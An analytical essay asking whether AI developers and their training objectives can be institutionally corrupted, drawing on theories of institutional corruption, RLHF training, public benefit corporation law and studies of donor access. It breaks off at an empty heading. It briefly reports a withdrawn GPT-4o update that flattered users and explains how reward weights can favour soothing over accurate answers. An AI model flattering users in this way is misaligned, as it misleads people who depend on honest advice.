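# Can AI Developers or Their Training Objectives Be Institutionally Corrupted Without Anyone Breaking the Law?

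## What institutional corruption is, and how AI models are trained

Institutional corruption is a lawful, systematic influence that diverts an institution from its purpose or subverts its legitimate procedures. Political theorists and lawyers first developed the idea to describe the US Congress, whose members depend on private donors to fund their campaigns, and others later applied it to medicine, auditing and banking. Unlike corruption in the everyday sense, it doesn't require anyone to take a bribe, break a law or intend harm. Whether the concept also applies to AI developers and their training objectives depends on what the theory requires and how the training works.

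### The Keating Five

The standard case, from the late 1980s, involves Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln Savings & Loan, a Californian savings bank with federally insured deposits. The regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, capped how much such banks could put into volatile investments, and an investigation found Lincoln more than $615 million over the cap, according to Time. In April 1987 five US senators (Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle) met the regulator's officials about the bank. Keating gave more than $1.3 million to the five men's campaigns and causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Probe Senators Who Aided Keating*. The government did not seize Lincoln until April 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put the eventual cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion.

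Cranston had raised the most, $994,000. Of this, $850,000 went to voter registration groups and only $39,000 to his own re-election committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991). In September 1987 his chief fund-raiser, Joy Jacobson, sent him a press clipping reporting that the regulator's chairman had put off a field visit to Lincoln. She called this good news for Keating and advised Cranston to ask him for $250,000, which he did. In November Keating's lobbyist delivered the cheques at a meeting where the senator also agreed to contact a regulator on Keating's behalf.

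The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston in November 1991. In its resolution, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991), the committee found that he had violated no law or specific Senate rule, had acted without corrupt intent, and had neither received nor intended to receive any personal financial benefit. But it also found that he had engaged in an "impermissible pattern of conduct" by closely tying his fund-raising to his official work. The committee only criticized the other four senators, either for their judgement or for how their conduct looked.

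Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, thought bribery was the wrong model for what had happened. *Mediated Corruption* (Thompson, 1993) describes a form of corruption that requires neither a corrupt motive nor an improper benefit to anyone. One difference is that a bribe enriches an official and does nothing for the institution, whereas campaign contributions are an institutional gain. This is a benefit the institution needs to do its job, since elections do not work unless candidates can pay to run.

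"Bribery" is also the wrong word for the favour. Part of a senator's job is to help constituents deal with government agencies, and Cranston had legitimate reasons to help this one. Lincoln employed hundreds of Californians, and thousands more held its deposits and bonds. An accountant's letter and a report by the economist Alan Greenspan also gave him reason to worry about how the regulator was treating the bank.

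In a bribery case, the link between the two must be a quid pro quo, one thing given in exchange for another, and Keating's lobbyist denied under a grant of immunity that there had been any. Thompson looked for the link in the conditions under which the senators worked. Senator Warren Rudman, who sat on the committee, said that a senator must decide whether to intervene for someone without regard to whether that person has contributed. In Cranston's office, the fund-raiser often sat in on meetings with potential donors about legislation and regulation, and she wrote to him that helpful contributors with pending business would "rightfully expect some kind of resolution". Running an office this way tends to undermine the norm Rudman described, regardless of what anyone in it intends.

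Cranston told the Senate that no such established norm existed and asked how a senator could rationally refuse proper help to someone merely because that person had given money: "Can you only help people who haven't contributed?" Rudman called the speech "poppycock" and insisted that other senators did not behave this way. But Cranston had a point about the rules, since the committee had acknowledged that no written standard governed interventions on behalf of contributors. This is consistent with Thompson's view that much of the work of fighting institutional corruption is writing the rules that will define it.

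### Lessig's definition

In 2013 the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, also at Harvard, offered a more general definition of institutional corruption as an influence with four features. It is systemic, meaning regular and predictable. It is strategic, meaning that someone uses it to make the institution deviate from its purpose, which excludes mere laziness. It is legal, "or even currently ethical", which separates it from bribery and allows for the rules to change once people recognise the problem. And it makes the institution less effective, either by turning it away from its purpose or by leaving it less able to fulfil that purpose. Damage to public trust or to the institution's trustworthiness counts if the institution needs trust to function, as a public health body does when it issues advice.

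Lessig illustrates institutional corruption with a compass, whose needle points to magnetic north until someone brings a magnet close and deflects it. The corrupting influence is most often money, but a shared ideology could affect a court in the same way. It might distort only the cases where ideology matters, leaving the court's other decisions as sound as before.

Lessig meant the definition as a diagnosis. Calling an influence corrupting does not settle whether anyone should stop it, because its benefits may outweigh its harms, or stopping it may do more harm than the influence does. He was willing to apply the term to the Mafia, and even to the *Washington Post*'s reporting on President Nixon, which weakened an administration's effectiveness and public standing for reasons he thought fully justified. Lessig knew this would seem strained to readers who hear an accusation in the word "corruption",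 but he replied that a tool of analysis need not contain a moral judgement, any more than a supply curve does.

An institution without a purpose cannot be corrupted in Lessig's sense. This matters much more for a company, whose purpose is open to argument, than for a legislature or a court.

### What the theories share

*Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) compares four leading accounts, including Thompson's own and Lessig's. The accounts disagree about which values the corruption damages and about the tests for it, but Thompson found that they broadly share three features.

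The influence benefits the institution while undermining it, so simply prohibiting it often fails. Campaigns still need money without donors, drug research needs funding, and auditors need fees. A reformer therefore has to find another source of money or a safer way to use the present one.

Institutional corruption also does not require corrupt motives. The people involved act in their official roles and can reasonably believe that they are doing their jobs. *Two Concepts of Corruption* (Thompson, 2013) gives this as one reason why institutional corruption gets less attention than it should, since the law and public opinion are both more comfortable condemning bad motives. Thompson still thought it was usually more damaging than individual corruption, because it is part of an organisation's routines, while individual misconduct in advanced societies tends to occur in isolated acts. The four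 theorists do not fully agree about motives, since one of them, Seumas Miller, typically requires that someone be culpable.

Researchers have applied the idea of institutional corruption to universities, hospitals, think tanks, banks, the mass media and sports associations. This shows that the theory isn't confined to governments, but not that it applies to AI developers.

### How a developer trains and releases a model

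An AI developer is a company that trains and releases general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. Training begins with pre-training, in which software runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions, admit ignorance or decline dangerous requests.

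Those habits come from the next stage, post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, gives the fullest plain account by a developer. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the software adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. This cycle repeats over many prompts.

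Some of those ratings come from people, but people are too slow to rate every response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this with a second model. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. In the usual method, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

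1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score new answers by itself. It has learned what the raters preferred, which overlaps with what is accurate or good for the user but can differ from it.

Developers usually combine several signals. OpenAI said it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published specification for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The training objective is the weighted mix of such signals that training pushes the model to increase, and the weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a soothing one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy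 carries 80% of the weight, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. At equal weights, the soothing answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Changing the weights can therefore lead a model to favour soothing answers without anyone instructing it to.

Before release, the developer checks the candidate model. In OpenAI's process as of May 2025, staff ran it through standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, experienced employees spent time talking to it, and safety evaluations could block the launch. If the model still looked like an improvement, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of users on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. People then considered all these results and decided whether to launch, without a formula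 for combining them.

Usage patterns are a kind of engagement metric, a measure of use such as daily active users, return rate or session length. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) called engagement "a euphemism for maximizing time used, return visits, and, ultimately, revenue", and asserted that chatbot makers had built their products around it from the start. OpenAI's account supports a narrower claim, that usage patterns are evidence for the release decision. The reward signals it names include users' approval but not their time, though OpenAI says the list is incomplete, so this does not refute the commentary. The account does show that commercial information can reach a model through the training objective or through the choice of which trained model to release.

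### The company's legal purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI converted to this form in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, whose shares began trading after a public offering in November 2026, described its public benefit in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

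Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute sets no weights for these, and directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not report to the public. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty on account of the public benefit, so humanity, Anthropic's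 intended beneficiary, has no standing to sue.

The first Delaware ruling on these duties came in July 2026. Shareholders of a private company had sued over a financing deal that could lift two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that when directors of a public benefit corporation sell control, they don't have to seek only the best value for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary corporation do. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) concluded that boards acting in an informed and disinterested way should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm is also among the firms listed on Anthropic's filing.

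So the form permits directors to put the mission ahead of profit but does very little to compel them to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The form is also useful to the theory of institutional corruption because it puts a purpose in writing, whereas a critic of an ordinary company must first argue that it exists for something besides profit.

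### Three separate questions

One question is whether outside influence has corrupted the company. The evidence is in its sources of money, its stated purpose and how its people make decisions.

Whether influence has corrupted the training objective is a separate question. An objective is a formula that holds no office and owes nobody a duty, so the term can apply to it only indirectly, when the company's dependence on others has changed what the formula rewards. A reward signal can also go wrong through mismeasurement, without any outside influence. And a developer might yield to its investors on release dates or staffing without changing its reward signals.

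Theorists disagree about the role of blame in institutional corruption. Thompson holds that individuals can bear responsibility for failing to remove a corrupting practice even when none of them had a corrupt motive. Miller would call decline without a culpable agent "corrosion" rather than corruption, and his example is a court system whose service worsens over decades of shrinking budgets. The philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti traces every case back to somebody's culpable conduct. *On corrupt institutions* (Mitchell, 2024) looks for bad motives behind an institution's rules rather than in its people. The senators who judged Cranston cleared him of corrupt intent but gave him the most severe sanction the committee had the power to impose.

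## Which tests a company must meet to count as corrupted

All the main theorists of institutional corruption find it in a legislature that depends on private donations, so an auditor is a better case than Congress for telling their tests apart. Suppose a small accounting firm earns 70% of its fees from one listed manufacturer. Its job is to tell the manufacturer's shareholders whether the accounts are accurate, but in practice the managers decide each year whether to rehire it. The partner in charge often has lunch with the finance director, so she hears management's side of any dispute first. This year she accepts an optimistic sales forecast, which the accounting rules allow. Nobody has bribed her, and she thinks the forecast is reasonable.

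### How five theories judge the auditor

Thompson uses auditing as one of his examples, writing that an audit firm should not rely exclusively on fees from a company it audits. His 2018 test has three parts. First, the gain must be institutional, as fees are, because no audit firm can work without them. Second, the client gets an advantage in return, which takes the form of access more than action. The third part, called the tendency test, is that the link between the gain and the advantage must arise under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whatever anyone's motive.

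Thompson had earlier looked for a service that an official provided improperly, as the senators did for Keating. He later preferred to look for access, meaning a greater opportunity for influence than most other people have. Access need not be unfair or undeserved, or lead to any particular decision. The partner's lunches count as access because the shareholders don't get any. They become corrupting because the firm would probably close if it lost the client, which makes it hard for the partner to judge the figures on the evidence alone. Thompson would therefore reach the same verdict even if the sales estimate turned out to be right, but not if an independent body appointed the auditor and set the fee, because the fee would no longer depend on pleasing the managers.

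The verdict can also be a matter of degree. If the partner were hoping for a well-paid job with the manufacturer, her case would combine personal and institutional gain, and Thompson's framework allows for such hybrids.

Lessig's test requires fewer facts. His main type of institutional corruption is dependence corruption, in which an institution comes to depend on someone other than those it is meant to depend on. The auditor should answer to the shareholders, and its fee records are enough to show that it relies on the managers instead. Thompson grants that this simplicity is useful but objects that the test misses people who gain access without creating dependence, such as lobbyists who travel and socialise with a legislator but give nothing to the campaign. An auditor that shared offices with a client but earned only 3% of its fees from that client would raise the same difficulty.

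Mark Warren, a political theorist, defines corruption as "duplicitous exclusion". On his account, everyone a collective decision may affect should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake. Decision-makers corrupt the process when they claim to uphold this norm but break it, benefiting the people they include and harming those they exclude. Auditing is a fairly close parallel, although an audit isn't a democratic decision and Warren extends his account to markets only with substantial modifications. Investors have a stake in the auditor's opinion, and the audit firm claims to serve them, but it listens only to the managers.

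Warren's verdict then depends on the firm's sincerity. If the partner believes she is independent, there is no duplicity. Thompson thinks requiring duplicity excludes too much, because many people who take part in institutional corruption mean well and act in the open.

Miller counts conduct as corrupt only if it tends to undermine the institution's purpose or shared processes, or the character of someone who holds a role in it. That person must also have intended or foreseen the effect, or have been able to avoid contributing to it. The partner meets both conditions, since any accountant can foresee how depending on one client affects an audit, and she could have looked for others. But if the firm had once had forty clients and lost all but one as local factories closed, so gradually that nobody noticed or could have stopped it, Miller would call this institutional corrosion rather than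 corruption, as he does with his underfunded courts.

Corrosion is a narrower category than it seems, because Miller counts otherwise honest people in a corrupt system as corrupt if they could change it by acting together but do not. On this view, a partner at a large accounting firm is not excused just because she could not change the industry's fee arrangements alone.

Newhouse (2014) gave the strictest account in *Institutional Corruption*, arguing that the theory applies only to fiduciaries. A fiduciary has discretion over something that belongs to someone else, the principal, and must use it solely for the principal's purposes. Unlike a grocer, a trustee who manages a pension fund is a fiduciary. Congress also qualifies because its authority belongs to the public.

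The auditor is harder to place because it controls none of the shareholders' money and only gives an opinion. Newhouse used the category "Frauds" for institutions that mislead people without managing anything on their behalf, and she included rating agencies that market themselves as independent while taking fees from the firms they rate. By the same reasoning, the auditor could be accused of deception but would not count as institutionally corrupt. One could answer that the auditor does hold a power on the shareholders' behalf, since it inspects books that they have no way to inspect themselves.

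Two changes to the facts separate the theories further.

| Theorist | 70% of fees from one client | 3% of fees, but shared offices | Dependence that nobody noticed or could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Corrupt | Corrupt if the arrangement tends to subvert the audit | Corrupt |
| Lessig | Corrupt | No improper dependence | Corrupt, at least once the managers use their hold |
| Warren | Corrupt if the firm's claim to independence is insincere | Corrupt on the same condition | Not corrupt |
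| Miller | Corrupt | Corrupt if the partner could foresee or avoid the harm | Corrosion |
| Newhouse | Corrupt only if the auditor holds a power on the shareholders' behalf | The same | The same |

Part of the disagreement comes from two senses of "corruption". Gowder (2014), in *Institutional Corruption and the Rule of Law*, distinguished pollution, in which an outside force twists someone's character or will, from disloyalty, in which an agent uses a power held for someone else as her own. Pollution is not necessarily blameworthy and is usually met with treatment, as with a heroin addict, while disloyalty ordinarily deserves blame and is usually punished. Gowder classed Lessig's dependence corruption as pollution. On that view, the remedy for the auditor is more clients or a different paymaster, rather than striking off the partner.

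### Whether a company has a purpose to betray

Gowder's main example of disloyalty also shows why companies are a difficult case. Alice, a government tax collector, hides evidence against a tax evader who runs admissions at Yale, and in return he admits her son. She is corrupt because her power belongs to the government. Carol is a tax farmer, who has bought the right to collect taxes and keep the proceeds, as people could in France before the Revolution. If Carol makes the same deal, she wrongs nobody, because the power is hers to trade. A company that owns its models and pays for its own computers looks more like Carol than Alice.

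Newhouse makes a similar point with the idea of an obligatory purpose, which an institution must pursue to avoid wronging others. Legislatures have one because they coerce people, but a bakery has none and can bake pies for profit, charity or fun, or switch to making candlesticks, without doing anything wrong.

Her invented drug company, Profitable Pills, shows why a critic needs this step. The company picks its research projects strictly by expected profit, so it makes only products such as hair-loss remedies and wrinkle reducers. The American Heart Association then sends a series of attractive young representatives to charm the head of research, who lets his staff apply the rules loosely, and the company begins to develop heart drugs. The charity has corrupted the company if the company's purpose is making money, but not if its purpose is improving health. Similarly, if an AI developer's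 purpose is profit, a safety campaigner who charms an executive into bending the rules to delay a lucrative model is a corrupting influence.

Malcolm Salter of Harvard Business School believed that the theory did fit ordinary firms. *Lawful But Corrupt* (Salter 2010) is about gaming, in which a company exploits or shapes rules to defeat their intent without necessarily breaking them. He later widened the argument in *Short-Termism at Its Worst*, which describes institutional corruption as behaviour that an institution supports and that is not necessarily unlawful, and argues that executives' excessive focus on short-term results invites it.

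One of Salter's cases, as Newhouse reports it, is a fund that Citigroup built around subprime mortgage debt. The bank presented itself to customers as a neutral go-between, although it had influenced what went into the fund and bet against it. It had warned investors in general terms that it might do so, and it probably broke no law. Salter blamed the bank's conduct partly on bonuses tied to short-term share performance. Another case is the financial industry's lobbying for technical exemptions to the Volcker rule, which Congress intended to stop federally insured banks from trading on their own account.

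Newhouse sorted Salter's cases into different groups. Citigroup misled its customers, so it belongs with the Frauds. The lobbying banks endangered the public, which makes them what she called "Fiends". She accepted his cases as institutional corruption only when managers sacrificed a firm's long-term value for short-term gains, because managers owe shareholders a fiduciary duty. Salter's leading example was the savings and loan industry of the 1980s, which included Keating's bank. The duty to shareholders gives an ordinary company a narrow purpose that influence can corrupt. A developer that eroded its users' trust to raise this quarter's subscriptions might qualify, but on this test it would have betrayed its investors, not its users.

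A company's claim to have a broader purpose proves little on its own. Reuters Events' *The morality of gaming, top-ten papers worth reading*, which summarised Salter's 2010 paper, noted that codes of ethics are clearly not enough and that Enron had one of the best.

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than a code of ethics. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Both companies are public benefit corporations, and Anthropic's stated public benefit includes the long-term benefit of humanity. Developers that are ordinary corporations, such as Meta, have no comparable legal commitment.

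Read literally, OpenAI's sentence would settle the question under Newhouse's test, but a fiduciary relationship usually begins when a principal hands something over, and humanity has not handed OpenAI anything. Delaware law also gives humanity no enforceable claim on the directors of a public benefit corporation. A narrower duty is more plausible. Newhouse's examples of what a fiduciary may hold include money, confidential information and legal rights, so a developer whose AI agent manages a user's bank account might owe that user a fiduciary duty, even if it owes none to the rest of the world.

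A public benefit corporation also has several purposes. Newhouse accepts that a principal can have more than one, such as low risk and high growth, but says the principal and the fiduciary must then agree on how to weigh them. Delaware's statute leaves the weighing to the directors. When such a company releases a model sooner than its safety staff would like, an outsider may not be able to tell whether money has diverted it from its purpose or the directors have weighed its purposes in a way the law permits.

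Lessig and Thompson require less. Lessig's definition applies to almost any institution with a recognised purpose, and the two companies' own documents state one. Thompson's framework covers any institution whose officials have authority to act for it and a duty to follow its legitimate procedures, which could include Meta. If an ordinary corporation tells the public that its safety reviewers can stop a release, but its need for revenue regularly makes that power ineffective, the company has a procedure that this need can subvert, whatever its ultimate purpose.

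Some critics object that people can reasonably disagree about which procedures are legitimate. Thompson quotes one who asked, "Who decides on the norms?" Purposes raise a similar problem because they can change. When Goldman Sachs went from a partnership to a public company in 1999, some partners thought the change had corrupted the firm, while others thought it had adopted a new purpose. Under Newhouse's rule, a principal may change the purpose, but a fiduciary may not change it alone.

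Thompson responds by concentrating on procedures. He argues that purposes are numerous and disputed, and that only a legitimate process can settle them, so corruption of the process is the more basic problem. He also thinks people can usually agree on enough of what makes a process legitimate to get started. In an institution that does not claim to be democratic, a legitimate process would at least require consulting members and considering their interests fairly.

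Newhouse had already argued that relying on procedures doesn't avoid the need to decide what an institution is for. In 2013 Thompson himself wrote that procedures are legitimate only if they protect an institution's pursuit of its primary purposes. Profitable Pills had rigorous procedures, but we have to decide what the company was for before we can say whether the charity corrupted it by undermining them.

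A developer's own documents partly solve this problem, since a critic can hold the company to what it wrote. The less a developer promises, the harder it is to corrupt by this standard. That isn't unfair, because a company can do harm without being corrupted. Newhouse's Fiends, for example, do serious wrong, and she thinks the complaint against them should be about the people they hurt.

### Corruption or market failure

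A broad theory of institutional corruption can also include problems that already have better names. *À quoi sert la conception institutionnelle de la corruption ?* (Néron, 2014) gives two examples. Some factories pollute the air without paying for it, so consumers get cheap goods while people living nearby are harmed. Other firms obey the law on false advertising but still hide information and fool their customers. These practices are lawful, regular and predictable, and they prevent markets from allocating resources efficiently, so the broad theory seems to count them as clear cases of corruption.

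Economists would call them market failures, meaning harms that arise because prices and competition leave out some costs or information. Néron, who was sympathetic to the theory, could not see what the word "corruption" added. He pointed out that governments built much of the welfare state to correct market failures and unfair distributions, and that its defenders did not justify it as a fight against corruption. He worried that the wrong diagnosis would also make the possible reforms harder to see.

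Néron found a different problem when Lessig narrowed the theory to failures caused by systemic influences, such as money. A theory about how money sways the people inside an institution begins to look like an account of ordinary corruption with more attention to the system. Thompson thought Néron underestimated the breadth of Lessig's idea, but he agreed with him about pollution and said his own three-part test excludes it. A polluting factory that sells cheap goods isn't giving its customers privileged access, and it doesn't necessarily subvert any procedure its managers were supposed to follow.

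The objection is strong against anyone who applies the label to AI companies in general. Suppose a chatbot gives agreeable answers because its users can't tell pleasant advice from good advice and will pay for pleasant advice. If the developer's only purpose is profit, hidden information explains the whole problem. Calling the developer corrupted adds something only if it had a purpose or a review procedure that should have prevented this, and dependence on users' payments weakened that purpose or procedure. Establishing corruption therefore takes evidence about how the company made its decisions, in addition to the evidence about users and prices that can establish the market failure.

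The same product can involve both a market failure and institutional corruption, and the remedies differ. Better information for users, or liability for bad advice, would address the market failure but would not necessarily make the developer less dependent on the people who pay it.

### The cost of a loaded word

In *The Poverty of "Corruption"*, Boatright and Flynn (2016) objected to the word itself. They noted that Americans are much more likely than citizens of other Western democracies to call their government corrupt, yet slightly less likely than people in similar countries to report having encountered corruption themselves. Their explanation draws on Bruce Cain's work. The US Supreme Court accepts preventing corruption as the only constitutional reason to limit political spending, so reformers have looked for corruption everywhere and stretched the word to cover what they found.

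Boatright, a social scientist, and Flynn, a philosopher, thought that stretching the definition of corruption did harm. Calling people corrupt suggests that any argument they make is self-serving and shouldn't be taken at face value. Saying that only the system is corrupt may not help, since listeners can reply that the people in it are complicit. A stretched definition can also turn questions of degree, such as how much industry funding a researcher may accept, into yes-or-no questions. And once people use the word to attack political opponents, research on bribery and vote-buying comes under suspicion too.

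Cain's explanation makes it harder to justify calling AI developers corrupt. Legislators can regulate a company on grounds of safety, fraud or competition without proving that it is corrupt, so critics don't need the term for a regulation to survive a court challenge.

Still, ordinary usage has never followed the law exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that US companies could lawfully offer bribes to win foreign contracts until 1977, and few people would say the practice became corrupt only when Congress banned it. Thompson adds that disputes over the boundary are normal, because legislators have to draw it. When a union movement gives money to a party that then makes it easier for unions to recruit, the exchange may support democracy. A legislature could still forbid it if the money came from a secret fund that union members never approved.

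These replies justify the concept better than they justify accusing a company of it. Lessig can insist that his definition is a neutral diagnosis, but an engineer who reads that her employer is institutionally corrupt will reasonably take it as a comment on herself. A critic can avoid much of this problem by naming the dependence, the procedure and the evidence that the dependence affected the procedure.

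### When the company is the corrupting influence

Many complaints about AI companies concern their influence over governments, which is different from influence over the companies. The usual name for this problem is regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, defined as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

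The experts described several channels of influence, including agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13), influence through academia (10), and the selective release or withholding of information (9). One example of agenda-setting was companies' claim that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China. One interviewee said that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Thompson describes campaign donors similarly.

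Even so, most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. Most were more concerned about weak regulation, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. These opinions are nearly three years old. At the time, no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the interviewees could say little about how industry might influence enforcement.

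Wei and colleagues also asked what regulation should achieve, and their respondents named 14 different goals, which shows how hard it is to establish that an outcome goes against the public interest. Thompson's test doesn't require a bad outcome. A legislature could count as institutionally corrupt because of the conditions under which it gives companies access, even if every law it passed were sensible. The finding that industry had not captured policy therefore doesn't show that the policy process wasn't institutionally corrupt.

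Capture would not show that the companies were corrupted, either. An ordinary corporation that lobbies to weaken a safety law may be serving its shareholders as it should. The same lobbying by a developer with a public purpose is evidence worth examining, but its executives might sincerely think the law is bad, and neither Thompson nor Lessig counts honest mistakes as corruption. Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. That comes closer to what Warren calls duplicity, especially if the company also claims to speak for the people the law would protect.

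Anyone who claims that an AI developer is institutionally corrupt should be able to answer these questions:

1. What purpose or procedure did the company commit itself to, and who had the right to change it?
2. Who supplies something the company needs, and could they withdraw it?
3. What do they get in return, such as a hearing or a say in decisions, that other affected people do not?
4. Do these conditions tend to subvert the procedure, and could an honest mistake or a badly measured goal explain the result just as well?
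5. Would the same harm occur at a company with no purpose except profit? If so, does "market failure" already cover it?
6. Who foresaw the effect or could have prevented it, alone or with others?
7. Is the company the institution that someone has diverted from its purpose, or is it diverting another institution?

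## What studies of Congress, medicine and finance show about lawful dependence

Thompson and Lessig both assume that people who rely on someone's money treat that person differently, even when nobody asks them to. This is hard to test because donors tend to give to people who already agree with them. A senator who takes donations from oil companies and votes for drilling might have voted the same way without the donations. Researchers therefore look for cases in which the dependence, or people's knowledge of it, changed while little else did. They have found a few in politics, credit rating and auditing, but most of the evidence from medicine is correlational.

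### Donors' access to Congress

Members of Congress need a lot of money and get it from few people. In lectures covered by University of Chicago Magazine's *Under the influence*, Lessig said members spend between 30% and 70% of their time raising money for re-election. He put the number of donors who matter at about 150,000, or 0.05% of the population. He also said the candidate with the most money wins 94% of the time, but donors like to back likely winners, so we can't infer from this figure how many elections the money decided.

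Political scientists have long looked for the influence of donations on how members of Congress vote, with little success. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, cited a survey that found more than 75% of research on campaign finance was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. They explained that such studies can be biased in either direction. If interest groups give to their allies, donations and votes will be correlated even if the money changes nothing. But if groups give mainly to undecided members and win some of them over, those who took money may still support the group less often than loyal allies who got none, which would hide a real effect. A member may also be attentive to someone who has never donated to her, in the hope that he will.

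Kalla and Broockman avoided these problems with a randomised experiment on access. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet a co-sponsor of the bill, to ask for a half-hour meeting. About a dozen local people had agreed to attend in each district, and all of them had given money to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of similar ones and picked 64 at random from across the groups. The emails to those 64 described the attendees as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

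In the offices told about the donations, 12.5% of the groups met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% in the others. When the next most senior staff are included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. If the wording had made no difference, gaps this large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time. The chance of getting any meeting hardly changed (48% against 43%), so the word "donors" mainly affected the seniority of the person the group met.

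This finding is causal, but it rests on only eight offices in the 12.5% group and three in the 2.4% group, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than fivefold. For meetings with members of Congress, the gap was 7.8% against 2.4%, and chance is a more plausible explanation for that gap than for the first (p = 0.07). Kalla and Broockman also could not tell why the offices responded differently. Staff may have hoped for money, or they may have assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill.

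The email didn't say that anyone had donated to the member receiving it, and it offered nothing in return. The experiment therefore suits Thompson's theory, which concerns privileged access and doesn't require a deal. It provides little evidence about whether access changes policy, because only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. So there is better evidence that donations buy access than that they buy votes, partly because researchers can randomise meeting requests much more easily than donations.

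A field experiment with local governments had a different result. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five large states and found no evidence that donors had better access. This may be because officials must by law answer such requests from anyone, while nobody has a right to meet a congressman's chief of staff. Local officials may also need donors less than members of Congress do.

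### Drug companies' money in medical research

Clinical trials are expensive, and much of the money comes from the companies whose products they test. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the largest attempt to measure the effects of this funding, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The review combined 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

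Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects and could not establish a difference in either direction.

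By the usual standards, the industry's studies were at least as well designed as the others. The reviewers found no difference in how studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when researchers interpret their findings, where they have the most room for judgement. Some may also enter before a trial begins, since a company can choose to test its drug against a weak competitor, which a checklist of sound methods would not catch.

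The comparison shows only a correlation, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks can't explain, but some of what they measured could come from companies choosing to fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

Drug companies also court doctors directly, with free samples, meals and travel. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites several studies as evidence that gifts and sponsorship bias doctors, and notes that doctors strenuously deny it. Comparing the prescriptions of doctors who accept meals with those of doctors who don't cannot by itself prove that meals influence prescribing, because sales representatives have good reason to take lunch to the doctors who are most likely to prescribe the drug anyway.

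### Drug approvals and deadlines

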